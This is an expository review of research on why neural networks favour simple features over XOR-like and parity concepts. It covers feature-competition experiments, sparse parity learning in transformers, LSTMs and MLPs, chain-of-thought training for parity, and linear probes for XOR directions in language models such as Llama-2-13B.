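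In one dataset, each example had 50 features, and each feature predicted the label perfectly. One feature was linear, with positive values for one class and negative values for the other. The other 49 were more complex, with five bands each. To test which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling the other 49 together didn't affect accuracy and left the network's scores essentially the same. A network with 2,000 hidden units also relied only on the linear feature when there were 249 complex ones. When the linear feature was removed, networks learned the complex features perfectly from the same number of examples.

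Networks also relied only on a five-band feature when the alternatives had seven bands. A boundary for five bands needs four linear pieces, so neither kind of feature was linearly separable in the input. Networks therefore favour features whose boundaries need fewer linear pieces, of which linear features are one case.

Shah and colleagues then made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Both halves indicated the class, but four standard image networks used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when only the photograph indicated the class.

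The simple feature kept its advantage even when it was less reliable. When a linear feature predicted 95% of labels and seven-band features predicted all of them, networks relied on the linear feature and got about 95% of test examples right. They fitted more than 98% of the training examples, so they must have memorized many of the exceptions. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% test accuracy. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not change the result. Hermann and Lampinen, however, had found a gradual shift between features, so networks do not always rely entirely on one.

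#### Why the complex feature loses

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. One input was linear, another had three bands, and the rest were noise. After a few steps of training, the hidden units' weights on the linear input were larger than those on the three-band input by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The weights on the three-band input had hardly changed from their random starting values.

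The likely reason resembles the staircase problem. In the three-band feature, one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 or +1. If the two outer values are equally common, both classes have the same average, so a small weight on this feature does not reduce the error at first. A small weight on the linear feature reduces the error immediately. Once the network classifies the examples correctly, little error remains to drive further learning.

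The readout in this proof has fixed random weights, and training changes only the hidden layer. The preference therefore cannot come from training the readout, although the output is still a weighted sum.

The proof also holds when the two classes are much closer together on the linear feature than on the three-band feature. A classifier that used all the features would then have a much wider input margin than one that used only the linear feature. This does not contradict theorems about readouts and large margins, because those theorems concern the margin in the activity of the layer below the readout, and here that layer barely responds to the three-band feature.

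### Early training and the effect of more data

A network that starts with a simple feature may later move on to a complex one. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared networks at each stage of training with a linear classifier on the raw inputs. They measured how much information the network's predictions gave about the labels, and how much of that information the linear classifier's predictions also gave.

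The tasks included telling digits 0–4 from 5–9 and animals from objects. When a network first matched the linear classifier's accuracy, the linear classifier accounted for 74% to 80% of the network's information about the labels, depending on the task. An artificial classifier with the same accuracy but random errors accounted for 2% to 52%. The early network therefore resembled the linear classifier in more than accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the network's decision boundary may still be very complex, because the two need to agree only on typical data.

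After training continued past the linear stage, the linear classifier still accounted for as much of the final network's performance as it had earlier, so the network added complex rules to the simple one rather than replacing it. In a harder image task, small convolutional networks with two, four and six layers matched successive stages of an 18-layer network's training, though the stages were less distinct for the larger of these small networks. These experiments concern functions that are linear in the input pixels, and they show only the order in which networks learn simple and complex functions.

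#### The compression account

Marty and colleagues used their account of learning as compression to predict how much data a network needs before it switches. A learner should adopt the complex rule when the number of training examples exceeds

N = (extra bits to describe the complex rule) / (bits it saves per example)

By this formula, the number of examples needed to switch from OR to XOR depends on the mix of examples. Suppose XOR takes 100 more bits to describe than OR. If the four kinds of object are equally common, XOR saves about 0.69 bits per example, and the switch comes after about 145 examples. If only 1% of objects are pink elephants and the other three kinds are equally common, XOR saves about 0.075 bits per example, and the switch comes after about 1,300 examples.

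Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as above or below 5. Each digit's colour also predicted the label, though less reliably than its shape. In a second set of tests, a small watermark at the edge of the image added information about the label, but using it required learning many arbitrary patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched from using colour to using shape in the first tests, and from shape to the watermark in the second. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across different levels of reliability and complexity. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

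More data therefore helped networks stop using a crude shortcut, but it could also lead them to learn a complicated rule that fails elsewhere. When the colour was less reliable, networks switched to shape earlier, as the formula predicts.

To estimate the length of a rule, the researchers trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra errors the networks made on new examples before they had learned it. A short rule is one that networks learn from few examples. The account can therefore predict the outcome of a competition well from separate measurements, but it does not explain why networks need fewer examples to learn some features than others. None of the features was an XOR. Another caution is that the training set in the seven-band experiment was large enough for networks to learn the complex features on their own, but too small for those features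 to displace a linear feature that was wrong 5% of the time.

### Unequal encoding without competition

In all these experiments, the network can ignore the hard feature and still perform as well or nearly as well. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed that option by training networks to output both features separately. The easy feature copied one input bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four other bits (their sum modulo 2). The two features were statistically independent, and the networks learned to compute both without error on new inputs.

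In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last hidden layer, from which the network computes each output as a weighted sum. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in this layer's activity, and the hard one about 5%. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned that feature, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one.

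The network still used the hard feature, despite its low share. The researchers calculated the difference between the network's average activity with a feature present and with it absent. Adding this difference to the network's activity, or subtracting it, flipped the answer for that feature and left the other answer unchanged. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change than for the easy one.

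#### Learning order and alternative codes

Part of the gap arises because networks learn the easy feature first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature alone and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had the larger share.

Another part comes from the ways a network can compute an XOR, either from OR and AND or from two units that each detect one of the combinations that make it true. On balanced data, XOR explains only a third of the variance of each of these units, because each unit also distinguishes between objects with the same XOR value. By contrast, "pink" explains all the variance of a unit that copies it. For parity of four bits, if a layer had one unit for each of the eight combinations that make it true, parity would explain only a fifteenth of the layer's variance, or about 7%. A complex feature can therefore explain a small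 share of the variance because of how the network computes it.

Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by measuring how much variance all 16 combinations of the four bits explained together, which covers every possible code for those bits. The results depended on the order of training.

| Training order | Variance explained by the feature itself | Variance explained by all combinations of its bits |
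|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Easy feature far ahead | Easy feature still well ahead |
| Hard feature first | Easy feature ahead by less | Gap gone, sometimes slightly reversed |

Learning order and the variety of codes thus account for the gap between them, but neither does so alone.

How common a feature is also affects how strongly networks encode it. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind appeared in 50% of examples and the other in 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rarer feature of each kind accounted for less of the variance in their representations. A rare "pink" would therefore have a weaker encoding than a common one, even if the two were equally complex.

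Deeper networks had larger gaps between the easy and hard features, but the bias has exceptions. Networks trained with Adam, a popular training method, and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard feature. Residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, encoded shape more strongly than colour in images of single objects, even though they learned colour first. In images with three objects, the properties of one object accounted for more variance in both kinds of image network than whether the other two matched, the more XOR-like feature, but this difference was very small by the last hidden layer.

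### Language models

Pretrained language models have already learned features from large amounts of text, so a feature's availability depends on that training. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured availability by the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's values using a model that is learning to detect the feature. They predicted that a model would need less evidence to adopt a feature that was easier to extract.

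The first tests used small networks that read sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. The true rule was sometimes equally easy, such as the presence of the number 1, and sometimes hard, such as "the first number equals the last". This equality rule extends "both or neither", the complement of XOR, from two values to many. Its measured difficulty was about 398,000 bits, compared with about 290 for the presence of a 1.

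Half of the 200,000 training examples satisfied both the rule and the shortcut, and the other half satisfied neither. The researchers then replaced some examples with counterexamples that contained a 2 but broke the rule. For the easy rule, replacing 200 examples, or 0.1% of the data, was enough to eliminate errors. For the hard rule, networks still made errors even when much of the data contradicted the shortcut.

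The errors on the hard rule fit poorly with the weak form of the hypothesis. Training never included a sequence that satisfied the rule without containing a 2. Networks learned to answer "yes" when a sequence satisfied the rule and contained a 2, but often answered "no" when it satisfied the rule without a 2. Their answers therefore resembled an AND of the rule and the shortcut more than the rule itself. A network can learn an AND instead of one of its parts if that part is hard enough to extract.

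Lovering and colleagues found the same overall relationship when they fine-tuned pretrained models, including BERT and GPT-2, to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Across 20 datasets, how well a model used the grammatical rule depended on how extractable the rule was relative to the shortcut and on how many counterexamples the data contained.

#### Training on the diagonal

In 2026, researchers ran a larger series of experiments without counterexamples. They trained a language model to distinguish Spanish texts containing code from English prose, then tested it on the other two combinations, Spanish prose and English texts containing code. Four rules fit the training data, and each gives a different pair of answers on the test, where "yes" means that a text belongs in the same class as the Spanish texts containing code.

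| Rule | Spanish prose | English code |
|---|---|---|
| "Spanish" | yes | no |
| "code" | no | yes |
| Spanish AND code | no | no |
| Spanish OR code | yes | yes |

XOR is not one of the candidate functions, because it gives the same answer for both training cells. The experiment therefore tests only the weak form of the hypothesis, which concerns single features and AND.

The model sorted the new texts by language. The researchers repeated the test with pairs drawn from 37 features, such as capital letters, emotional tone and lying, on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They gave each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating, and the scores predicted the winner in 92% of the pairs not used to calculate them. The model usually followed the winning feature to a similar degree in both test cells, as expected from a single-feature rule but not from an AND or OR. When two features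 were roughly equal in strength, about 40% of training runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every text.

Adding a third cell, labelled by the weaker feature, means that the stronger feature alone can no longer explain the training labels. The model then labelled the fourth cell by the weaker feature in 69% of pairs, but consistently failed to do so when the features differed greatly in strength. If a model fits the three training cells but labels the fourth by the stronger feature, its four answers form an AND or an OR, much as in the experiments with number sequences.

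### Varying the readout

Competition experiments show that networks often rely on an easy feature when a hard one would work as well or better, and that enough of the right data can reverse this. They do not show that the linear readout causes this bias, because almost all of them vary the features and the data but use a linear readout in every network.

A linear readout would produce such a preference if the layer below encoded the features unequally, because the readout with the smallest weights relies on features in proportion to their variances. In the networks that learned both features, the easy one had ten times the variance of the hard one, so it would contribute ten elevenths of that readout's score when the two agree.

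The language-model contests agree with this when the researchers trained only a linear probe. A feature's strength closely tracked the size of its activity pattern, meaning the average difference in activity between texts with and without the feature. Strength tracked size less closely under fine-tuning, which changes every layer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.63 when the researchers averaged activity over the whole text, and 0.85 when they measured it just before the model answered.

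A further test by Lampinen and colleagues came closest to varying the readout itself. They kept the representations of networks that had learned both features and trained new classifiers on them. The new label depended equally on the easy and the hard feature. When both features predicted it weakly, the classifiers relied on them about equally, but as both became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. Linear and non-linear classifiers gave similar results. This suggests that the unequal encoding of the features matters more than whether the classifier is linear, at least once the network has learned that encoding.

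The networks that produced this encoding were trained with linear readouts, and those readouts might have helped make it unequal. None of the studies reviewed here trains otherwise identical networks from the start with different kinds of readout. Such a test would need care, because the usual non-linear classifier is itself a small network that ends in a weighted sum, so adding one only moves the linear readout a few layers up. A readout that compared the network's activity on each input with stored examples would be a clearer contrast.

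## Learning parity and other Boolean functions across architectures

Networks with different architectures often end in a linear readout and differ in the layers below it. If the readout were the main source of a bias against XOR-like concepts, all these networks should have a similar bias. A common test is sparse parity, in which each input is a string of n random bits, the label is the parity of k of them, and the network has to learn which k bits matter. With k = 2, the label is the XOR of two bits, and the other bits are irrelevant.

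### Why parity is hard

Suppose the label is the parity of bits 3, 8 and 20. The parity of bits 3 and 8 and the parity of bits 3, 8 and 21 each match the label on half of all inputs, which is no better than guessing. A learner that has found two of the three bits therefore gets no sign that it is close. The staircase results describe this obstacle.

A few dozen examples are enough to identify which ten of fifty bits determine a parity. There are about ten billion possible sets of ten bits, but each label rules out about half of the sets that remain. Finding the right set is still hard for gradient descent because it learns from averages over many examples, and those averages contain very little information about a parity.

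Theorists study such methods through statistical queries. In each query, the learner chooses a function of the input and the label and receives its average over the data, accurate to within some tolerance. If a function has a mean square of 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities sum to at most 1, because different parities are uncorrelated. With a tolerance of 0.01, at most 10,000 parities can noticeably affect the answer, so each query can rule out at most that many candidates. Ten billion candidates therefore require about a million queries. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the number of queries grows in proportion to nᵏ, like the number of possible sets.

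A similar bound applies directly to gradients. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) builds on a 2017 theorem that the gradient's variance across target parities is at most F²/N, where F is an upper limit on the size of the model's own gradient and N is the number of candidate parities. For 32 relevant bits out of 64, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so changing the target typically changes the gradient by less than a billionth of F. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, too few to register such a change in a gradient of size F.

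The theorem covers any differentiable model, whatever its last layer, but not methods that combine individual examples instead of averaging over them. One such method, Gaussian elimination, treats each example as an equation and solves parity quickly as long as the labels contain no errors.

### The plateau and the jump

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network to learn the parity of two to four bits in strings of 10 to 30 bits. Each configuration had a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs succeeded. For a parity of k bits in a string of n, the number of training steps grew as n^O(k), meaning n raised to some multiple of k. If the exponent is k, doubling n multiplies the training time for a three-bit parity by eight.

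Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of training and then rose rapidly to 100%. The evidence suggests that the network was not searching at random during this plateau. A random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but none of a million training runs finished unusually early. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network received.

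During the plateau, the network makes progress that its accuracy does not reflect. For example, a single rectified linear unit has five inputs, each +1 or −1, and weights that all start at 1. The label is the product of the first two inputs, which is XOR's complement, and training rewards agreement between output and label. Averaged over all 32 possible input strings, the first step raises each relevant weight by 3/16 of the step size and lowers each irrelevant one by 1/16. The unit cannot compute the label, but its weights are already larger on the two relevant inputs. With n inputs, k of them relevant, this difference shrinks as n grows, in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so the network needs about nᵏ⁻¹ examples to detect it.

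Some networks in these experiments had no ordinary linear readout. One kind multiplied k weighted sums together instead of adding up hidden units. Another was a single unit whose output rises and falls like a sine wave as its weighted sum increases. Both can express parity more directly than a standard network, but their training times still grew as n^O(k). For a simplified version of the multiplying network, Barak and colleagues proved that on long inputs with at least three relevant bits, the error rate stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the training time. So parity is still hard to learn without a linear readout. The type of hidden unit did affect the plateau, which disappeared in wide networks whose units raise their weighted sum to the k-th power.

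### What a bias toward low sensitivity penalizes

Comparisons between architectures often measure a function's simplicity by its average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. For functions of five bits, we can count these flips by hand.

| Function | Inputs where a flip changes the answer | Average sensitivity | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
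| AND of all five | all ones (5 flips); five inputs with a single zero (1 flip each) | 10/32 = 0.31 | 5 |
| one bit | all 32 (1 flip each) | 1 | 1 |
| majority | 20 inputs with two or three ones (3 flips each) | 60/32 = 1.88 | 5 |
| XOR of two bits | all 32 (2 flips each) | 2 | 2 |
| parity of all five | all 32 (5 flips each) | 5 | 5 |

A function with random labels has an average sensitivity of 2.5. A bias toward low sensitivity strongly disfavours long parities and mildly disfavours XOR, but it favours AND over a single feature. By this measure "small striped pink male elephant" is simpler than "pink", because nearly all objects lack more than one of the features in the longer description. Such a bias supports the strong form of the hypothesis but contradicts the weak form.

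AND has the highest possible degree but the lowest sensitivity in the table because degree ignores the size of a term's coefficient, while average sensitivity depends on it. As Hahn and Rofin (2024) point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, average sensitivity is the sum of each term's degree times its squared coefficient. With labels of +1 and −1, the squared coefficient of AND's degree-5 term is only 1/256, while parity's only term has degree 5 and a squared coefficient of 1.

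### Transformers and recurrent networks

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read the input one item at a time and update an internal memory. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity much more often than LSTMs did. With the usual starting weights, both had low sensitivity and the gap was smaller.

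They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Both learned increasingly sensitive functions during training, but the transformers' functions were less sensitive than the LSTMs' once both fitted the data perfectly. When trained to classify the sentiment of real texts, transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs.

On parity, the better architecture depended on how many of the 40 bits were relevant.

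| Task | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | struggle to fit the data or generalize | generalize easily |
| Parity of 4 of the 40 bits | generalize well | fit all training data, stay near 50% on new data |

An LSTM can compute the parity of the whole string by storing one bit and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. For the sparse version, it must also keep track of its position in the string. A bias toward low-sensitivity functions may explain why transformers do better on the sparse version. The parity of four bits has a sensitivity of 4, but a random function of 40 bits has a sensitivity of about 20, so such a bias favours the parity over most functions that merely memorize the training data. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the bias they measured doesn't directly explain the transformers' success. Transformers also failed to generalize well on a sparse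 task with five relevant bits out of 100.

Transformers and LSTMs both have a linear readout, so the readout cannot explain why each succeeds on tasks where the other fails. It could at most contribute to a bias they share.

Hahn and Rofin trace the transformers' trouble with full parity to the layers below the readout. Attention takes a weighted average across positions, so changing one bit in a long string of n bits usually shifts the result by only about 1/n, yet it must reverse the parity. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard spread, can compensate by magnifying small differences, but a network that depends on extreme magnification is fragile. Hahn and Rofin proved that on long inputs, even tiny random changes to the weights of a transformer that computes parity will badly distort its output. The solution is therefore an isolated point in the space of weights,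 which training is unlikely to find.

Their lower limit on the damage is roughly the average sensitivity divided by n. As n grows, it approaches 1 for full parity and 0 for majority, whose sensitivity grows only as the square root of n. In networks trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, this fragility increased with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for majority. For an XOR of two features the limit is 2/n, which also approaches 0. So the theorem gives no reason to expect transformers to have trouble with "pink or an elephant but not both", however many other features the input contains.

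### Learning from noisy features

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined whether transformers and LSTMs can learn a rule from corrupted inputs. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each input bit with a fixed probability before training. They tested the models on clean strings. At each noise level, they trained 300 models of each kind, with varying starting weights and settings.

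Transformers did well at learning the majority vote of three or five bits hidden in strings of 20 to 50 bits. At moderate noise levels, the median transformer was more accurate than the best of 300 LSTMs. On the parity of four bits out of 20, many transformers and LSTMs failed. They succeeded about equally often without noise, but with noise only transformers learned the rule, reaching at least 95% accuracy on clean strings.

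These successes were unusual. The researchers also generated 3,200 random functions of a few bits, and the transformers failed on most of them, although their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible. This happened because the best rule for noisy inputs is often not the rule that produced the labels. Suppose noise flips each of two features 30% of the time. When the noisy input shows a pink elephant, the probability that the original was one is only 0.7², or 49%, so the best prediction is always "no". XOR is still learnable under the same noise. Its value changes only when noise flips exactly one of the features, which happens 42% of the time, so applying XOR to the noisy features gives the right answer 58% of the time. For parities of any length and majority votes among an odd number of bits, the best rule for noisy inputs is also the original rule.

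For every random function, the best rule for the noisy data was no more sensitive than the true rule. But a learner with no preference for simplicity would also learn the best rule, because it makes fewer errors on the training data. To separate a preference for simplicity from the effect of fitting the data, another experiment used the true rule "exactly three or four of these eight bits are ones", with noise flipping a fifth of the bits. The best rule for the noisy data is then "two, three or four ones". It is right about 62.4% of the time and the true rule about 62.0%, so the data hardly distinguish them, but its sensitivity is 2.6 and the true rule's is 3.5.

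Transformers moved toward the simpler rule, while LSTMs memorized the training data and learned neither. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers learned the true rule, but only if the term's strength was within a narrow range. The method failed on a majority vote among four bits, where the simpler rule predicts the noisy labels much better. The trap is good evidence that transformers prefer low sensitivity when both rules fit the data almost equally well, but weaker evidence about the random functions, where the wrong answer is both simpler and a better fit.

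### More data, longer parities

Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. Both were trained to predict the parity of half the bits in a string. MLPs reliably learned the rule for strings of up to 16 bits with 8,000 examples, and up to 22 bits with 80,000.

Transformers also succeeded on 16-bit strings with 8,000 examples, but more data could make them less accurate. The table gives their accuracy on new 18-bit strings, first with 10,000 training steps for every data set and then with steps proportional to the number of examples.

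| Training examples | Accuracy, 10,000 steps | Accuracy, steps scaled with data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.1% | 100% |

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformers scored only 50.6% even on their training data. They were still on the plateau, and ten times as much training got them past it. A more varied data set thus slows transformers' learning without making the rule unlearnable. The two settings for 8,000 examples are identical, so the gap between 75.7% and 70.5% shows how much results vary between runs. At 22 bits, the best transformers reached only 70.2%, even with 240,000 examples and 300,000 steps.

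Errors in the training labels reversed the ranking. MLPs tended to memorize the wrong labels, while transformers more often learned the parity despite them. In another test, Paren combined five parities in each input. The shortest parity used four bits and matched the label 60% of the time, while the longest used 12 bits and always matched it. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached nearly 78% accuracy, far above the best MLP. With much more data, the MLPs overtook the transformers.

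At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, so a shortage of parameters is unlikely to explain its trouble with long parities. Its tolerance of noise is harder to attribute to the architecture, because only the transformers were trained with weight decay and dropout, which both discourage memorization. The models also used different learning rates.

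### Writing out the steps

A transformer usually fails to compute the parity of a long string in a single step, but the task becomes easy if the model learns to write down intermediate results. It can output the parity of the first two bits, then of the first three, and so on, combining the previous result with one new bit each time. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit, however long the string. In their experiments, the fragility of the trained networks remained low even for strings of about 300 bits.

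Kim and Suzuki split the parity of k bits into a tree of k − 1 XORs, each combining two earlier values. In a 64-bit string, there are 2,016 possible pairs for an XOR in the first layer of the tree, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of 32 bits for the whole parity. They proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct result of every XOR. In experiments with 100,000 strings of 64 bits, a model trained only on final answers never improved on chance, while one trained on the intermediate steps solved the task. The model in their proof already contains a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their XOR, so it only has to learn which bits to combine.

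Training on the steps is not always enough. When the model had to build on its own earlier results during training instead of the correct ones, mistakes accumulated and it never got the final answer right. A check that blocked later steps until the earlier ones produced useful results solved this.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to compute the parity of all 50 bits in a string. Some training examples included every running result, and the rest gave only the final answer. When a quarter of the examples included the steps, the trained model wrote out steps about a quarter of the time and then got the answer right. Otherwise it answered immediately and was right half the time. The network could therefore compute parity in many steps but not in one, using the same weights and readout.

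When the model always gave its most likely response, it scored only 50%, even after training on more than 12 million examples. Its first output digit matches the start of a written-out answer, but it also matches half of the short answers. In the training data, 25% of examples continue after that digit and 37.5% stop there, so the model stops. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping once more than a third of the examples include the steps, and Tsilivis and colleagues found the same threshold in their experiments.

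Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, moved it past this threshold. The model is always right when it writes out the steps but only half the time when it answers immediately, so retraining it on only the correct answers doubles the odds that it writes out the steps. One round raises the share of written-out answers from 25% to 40%. In the experiments, a small amount of such training raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, and the typical response grew from one digit to 50.

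## Reading XOR features from trained language models

A linear readout can compute an XOR if the layer below supplies one suitable extra direction, so the strong form of the hypothesis depends partly on whether trained networks supply such directions. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that a language model that linearly represents two features tends to represent their XOR linearly too, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Sam Marks, who had studied how language models represent truth, thought this very unlikely and ran experiments in January 2024 to refute it, but the results supported Shah's claim.

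The disagreement arose from a method for finding, without labels, a direction in a model's activity that separates true statements from false ones. Shah and colleagues had added meaningless words such as "banana" and "shed" to prompts, and the method picked out XORs involving these words. Shah guessed that XORs were commonly readable, but did not claim that all of them would be. Readable XORs might benefit a model, because a layer with directions for two features and their XOR lets later units compute any of the 16 Boolean functions of the two features from a weighted sum.

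In this debate, a model "linearly represents" a feature if a linear probe can classify it accurately. This is a weak criterion because the model may never use the direction that the probe finds.

One of Marks's two reasons for doubt was the number of XORs. If the XOR of two features counts as a feature, then so does its XOR with a third, and n features produce about 2ⁿ combinations. A theorem by Forster implies that a layer needs at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions for linear probes to read every XOR of n features. The layer that Marks examined had 5,120 dimensions, enough for 24 features at most, so the claim cannot hold for XORs of arbitrarily many features. XORs of pairs need far fewer dimensions. That layer could hold 100 features and their 4,950 pairwise XORs with a separate dimension for each.

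Marks's other reason was that probes often work on data unlike their training data. If XOR directions were everywhere and as strong as the directions for single features, many of these probes should fail (see the worked example below).

### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Marks used the language model Llama-2-13B with 1,500 statements about which country a city is in and 1,500 negated ones. Half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Each statement had three yes-or-no features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy" has the first two but is false. Marks recorded the activity of layer 14 at the full stop ending each statement, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest.

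The probes classified XORs of these features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The most surprising case was "Alice" XOR "not", because it is hard to see how computing it would help a model. Marks also tried placing the names at the end, and using random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The XOR probes were again almost perfectly accurate.

Only accuracy on the test statements counts as evidence here, because a linear readout in 5,120 dimensions can fit almost any labels on 2,400 training statements, including random ones. On balanced data, above-chance test accuracy doesn't show that a probe has learned XOR, since a probe that computes OR already gets 75% right.

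A further test ruled out this shortcut. Marks subtracted the average activity of all negated statements from each negated statement's activity, and did the same for the affirmative ones. If the layer only added a pattern for "Alice" to a pattern for "not", this step would erase "not" and leave only the name, which predicts the XOR no better than chance. Probes could still classify "Alice" XOR "not" accurately, so the layer must encode something beyond the sum.

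As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each block of the model's weights, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall distribution of its weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because each word still produced a consistent input. Probes for their XOR were no more than 75% accurate, which is the accuracy of using OR to predict XOR. The XOR direction in the original model therefore came from training, not just from the model's size or architecture.

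### Doubts about the result

Some probes of the shuffled model scored well below 50%, which should not happen on independent test data. People discussing the results traced this to the small, carefully balanced dataset. Suppose it contains ten statements about India, five true and five false. If five true and three false ones are in the training set, a probe may learn to associate India with truth, but the two statements left for testing are both false. Marks then ran the probes on 10,000 other inputs as a check. This kind of dependence between training and test statements lowers test scores, so it cannot explain the nearly perfect results for XOR in the original model.

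Attempts to find the effect in other models had mixed results. One researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" before Amazon product reviews, using 100,000 examples and an unreleased model. Probes detected the name and the review's sentiment with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on their XOR, no better than predicting OR would. The researcher called this result preliminary. In Pythia-70m, a model with about 70 million parameters, others found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer, at training step 16,000.

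Marks's results show that one fairly large model encodes XORs of some conspicuous features, but the replications give little reason to think that every model does this or that it happens for every pair of features. One suggestion in the discussion was that models encode XORs only of their most strongly encoded features. That would fit the weaker result for sentiment, although the difference between the models may also explain it.

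### XOR directions as by-products

A layer could contain an XOR direction even if training did not push the network to compute that XOR. Fabien Roger tested the simplest version of this idea by passing strings of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers with residual connections. Probes could find XORs when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when each feature appeared only once.

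The earlier results on random features suggest why. Random units encode products of two features more weakly, relative to single features, as the number of separate inputs grows. When features are copied, the same number of inputs carries fewer distinct features, so each pair has more influence on a unit. Roger noted that transformers often encode features redundantly, but was unsure whether they do so enough for this explanation to work. Marks's shuffled model suggests that random layers alone are not enough, though shuffling may also have removed redundancy that training created.

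Another explanation is interference between features that a network computes with shared parts. For example, an attention head that carries information about both "Alice" and "not" to the end of the sentence has to divide its attention when both are present, so the pattern for "Alice" might be slightly weaker in negated statements. Any consistent departure from a plain sum of the two features' patterns lets a linear readout recover some information about their XOR, and in thousands of dimensions a probe can combine many small departures to become accurate. If this explanation is right, XOR directions should be common but weak.

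Marks favoured a related idea. A model benefits from detecting some conjunctions, such as the first name "Michael" with the last name "Jordan". If many such features each correlate slightly with the conjunction of "Alice" and "not", a probe could combine them to estimate the XOR. Marks was not fully satisfied with this idea either, because it requires many features that correlate more with the conjunction than with its parts.

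#### Networks trained to compute AND

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) showed how XOR can become readable in a network trained only on AND. The networks received 100 on-off features, usually with three on at a time, and had to output the AND of every pair. They had 1,000 hidden units for 4,950 pairs, too few for each pair to have its own. Instead, every unit contributed to every output.

For any two features, the hidden units fall into four groups, because each unit's weight on each feature is either about 0.1 or about −0.25. The groups respond differently enough to changes in the two features that a weighted sum of their responses can produce any Boolean function of the pair. These functions include AND, which the network was trained to compute, and XOR, which its training did not require.

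However, XOR requires larger weights. In Newgas's worked example, the squared weights on the four groups add up to about 267 for XOR and about 46 for a single feature. If both fit a probe's training data, a penalty on squared weights will push the probe toward the single feature. Newgas notes that a penalty on the absolute size of the weights can reverse this preference.

Freezing the hidden layer at random values gave similar readouts, which supports the view that XOR directions need little specific training. However, these directions depend on few features being present at once. With ten or more present, some of the smaller networks stopped computing AND and instead output about 0.4 times the sum of the two features. This is the same kind of additive solution that turns XOR into OR when the training data contains no pink elephants.

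Theoretical work supports a similar conclusion. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows how one hidden layer can make the AND of every pair of m features linearly readable, with a small error, as long as few features are present at once. The number of units in this layer grows roughly as the square root of m. A linear readout can then also compute the XOR of two features by combining their AND with the features themselves.

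#### Measuring the part that does not add up

Probes show whether an XOR can be read from a layer but not how strongly the layer encodes it. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how strongly six language models encode XOR-like combinations. They took 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and averaged each model's activity for each word separately as a noun and as a verb. They then split each average into an overall mean, a part for the word, a part for its class and a remainder specific to that word in that class. With only two words, this remainder would be exactly the XOR component.

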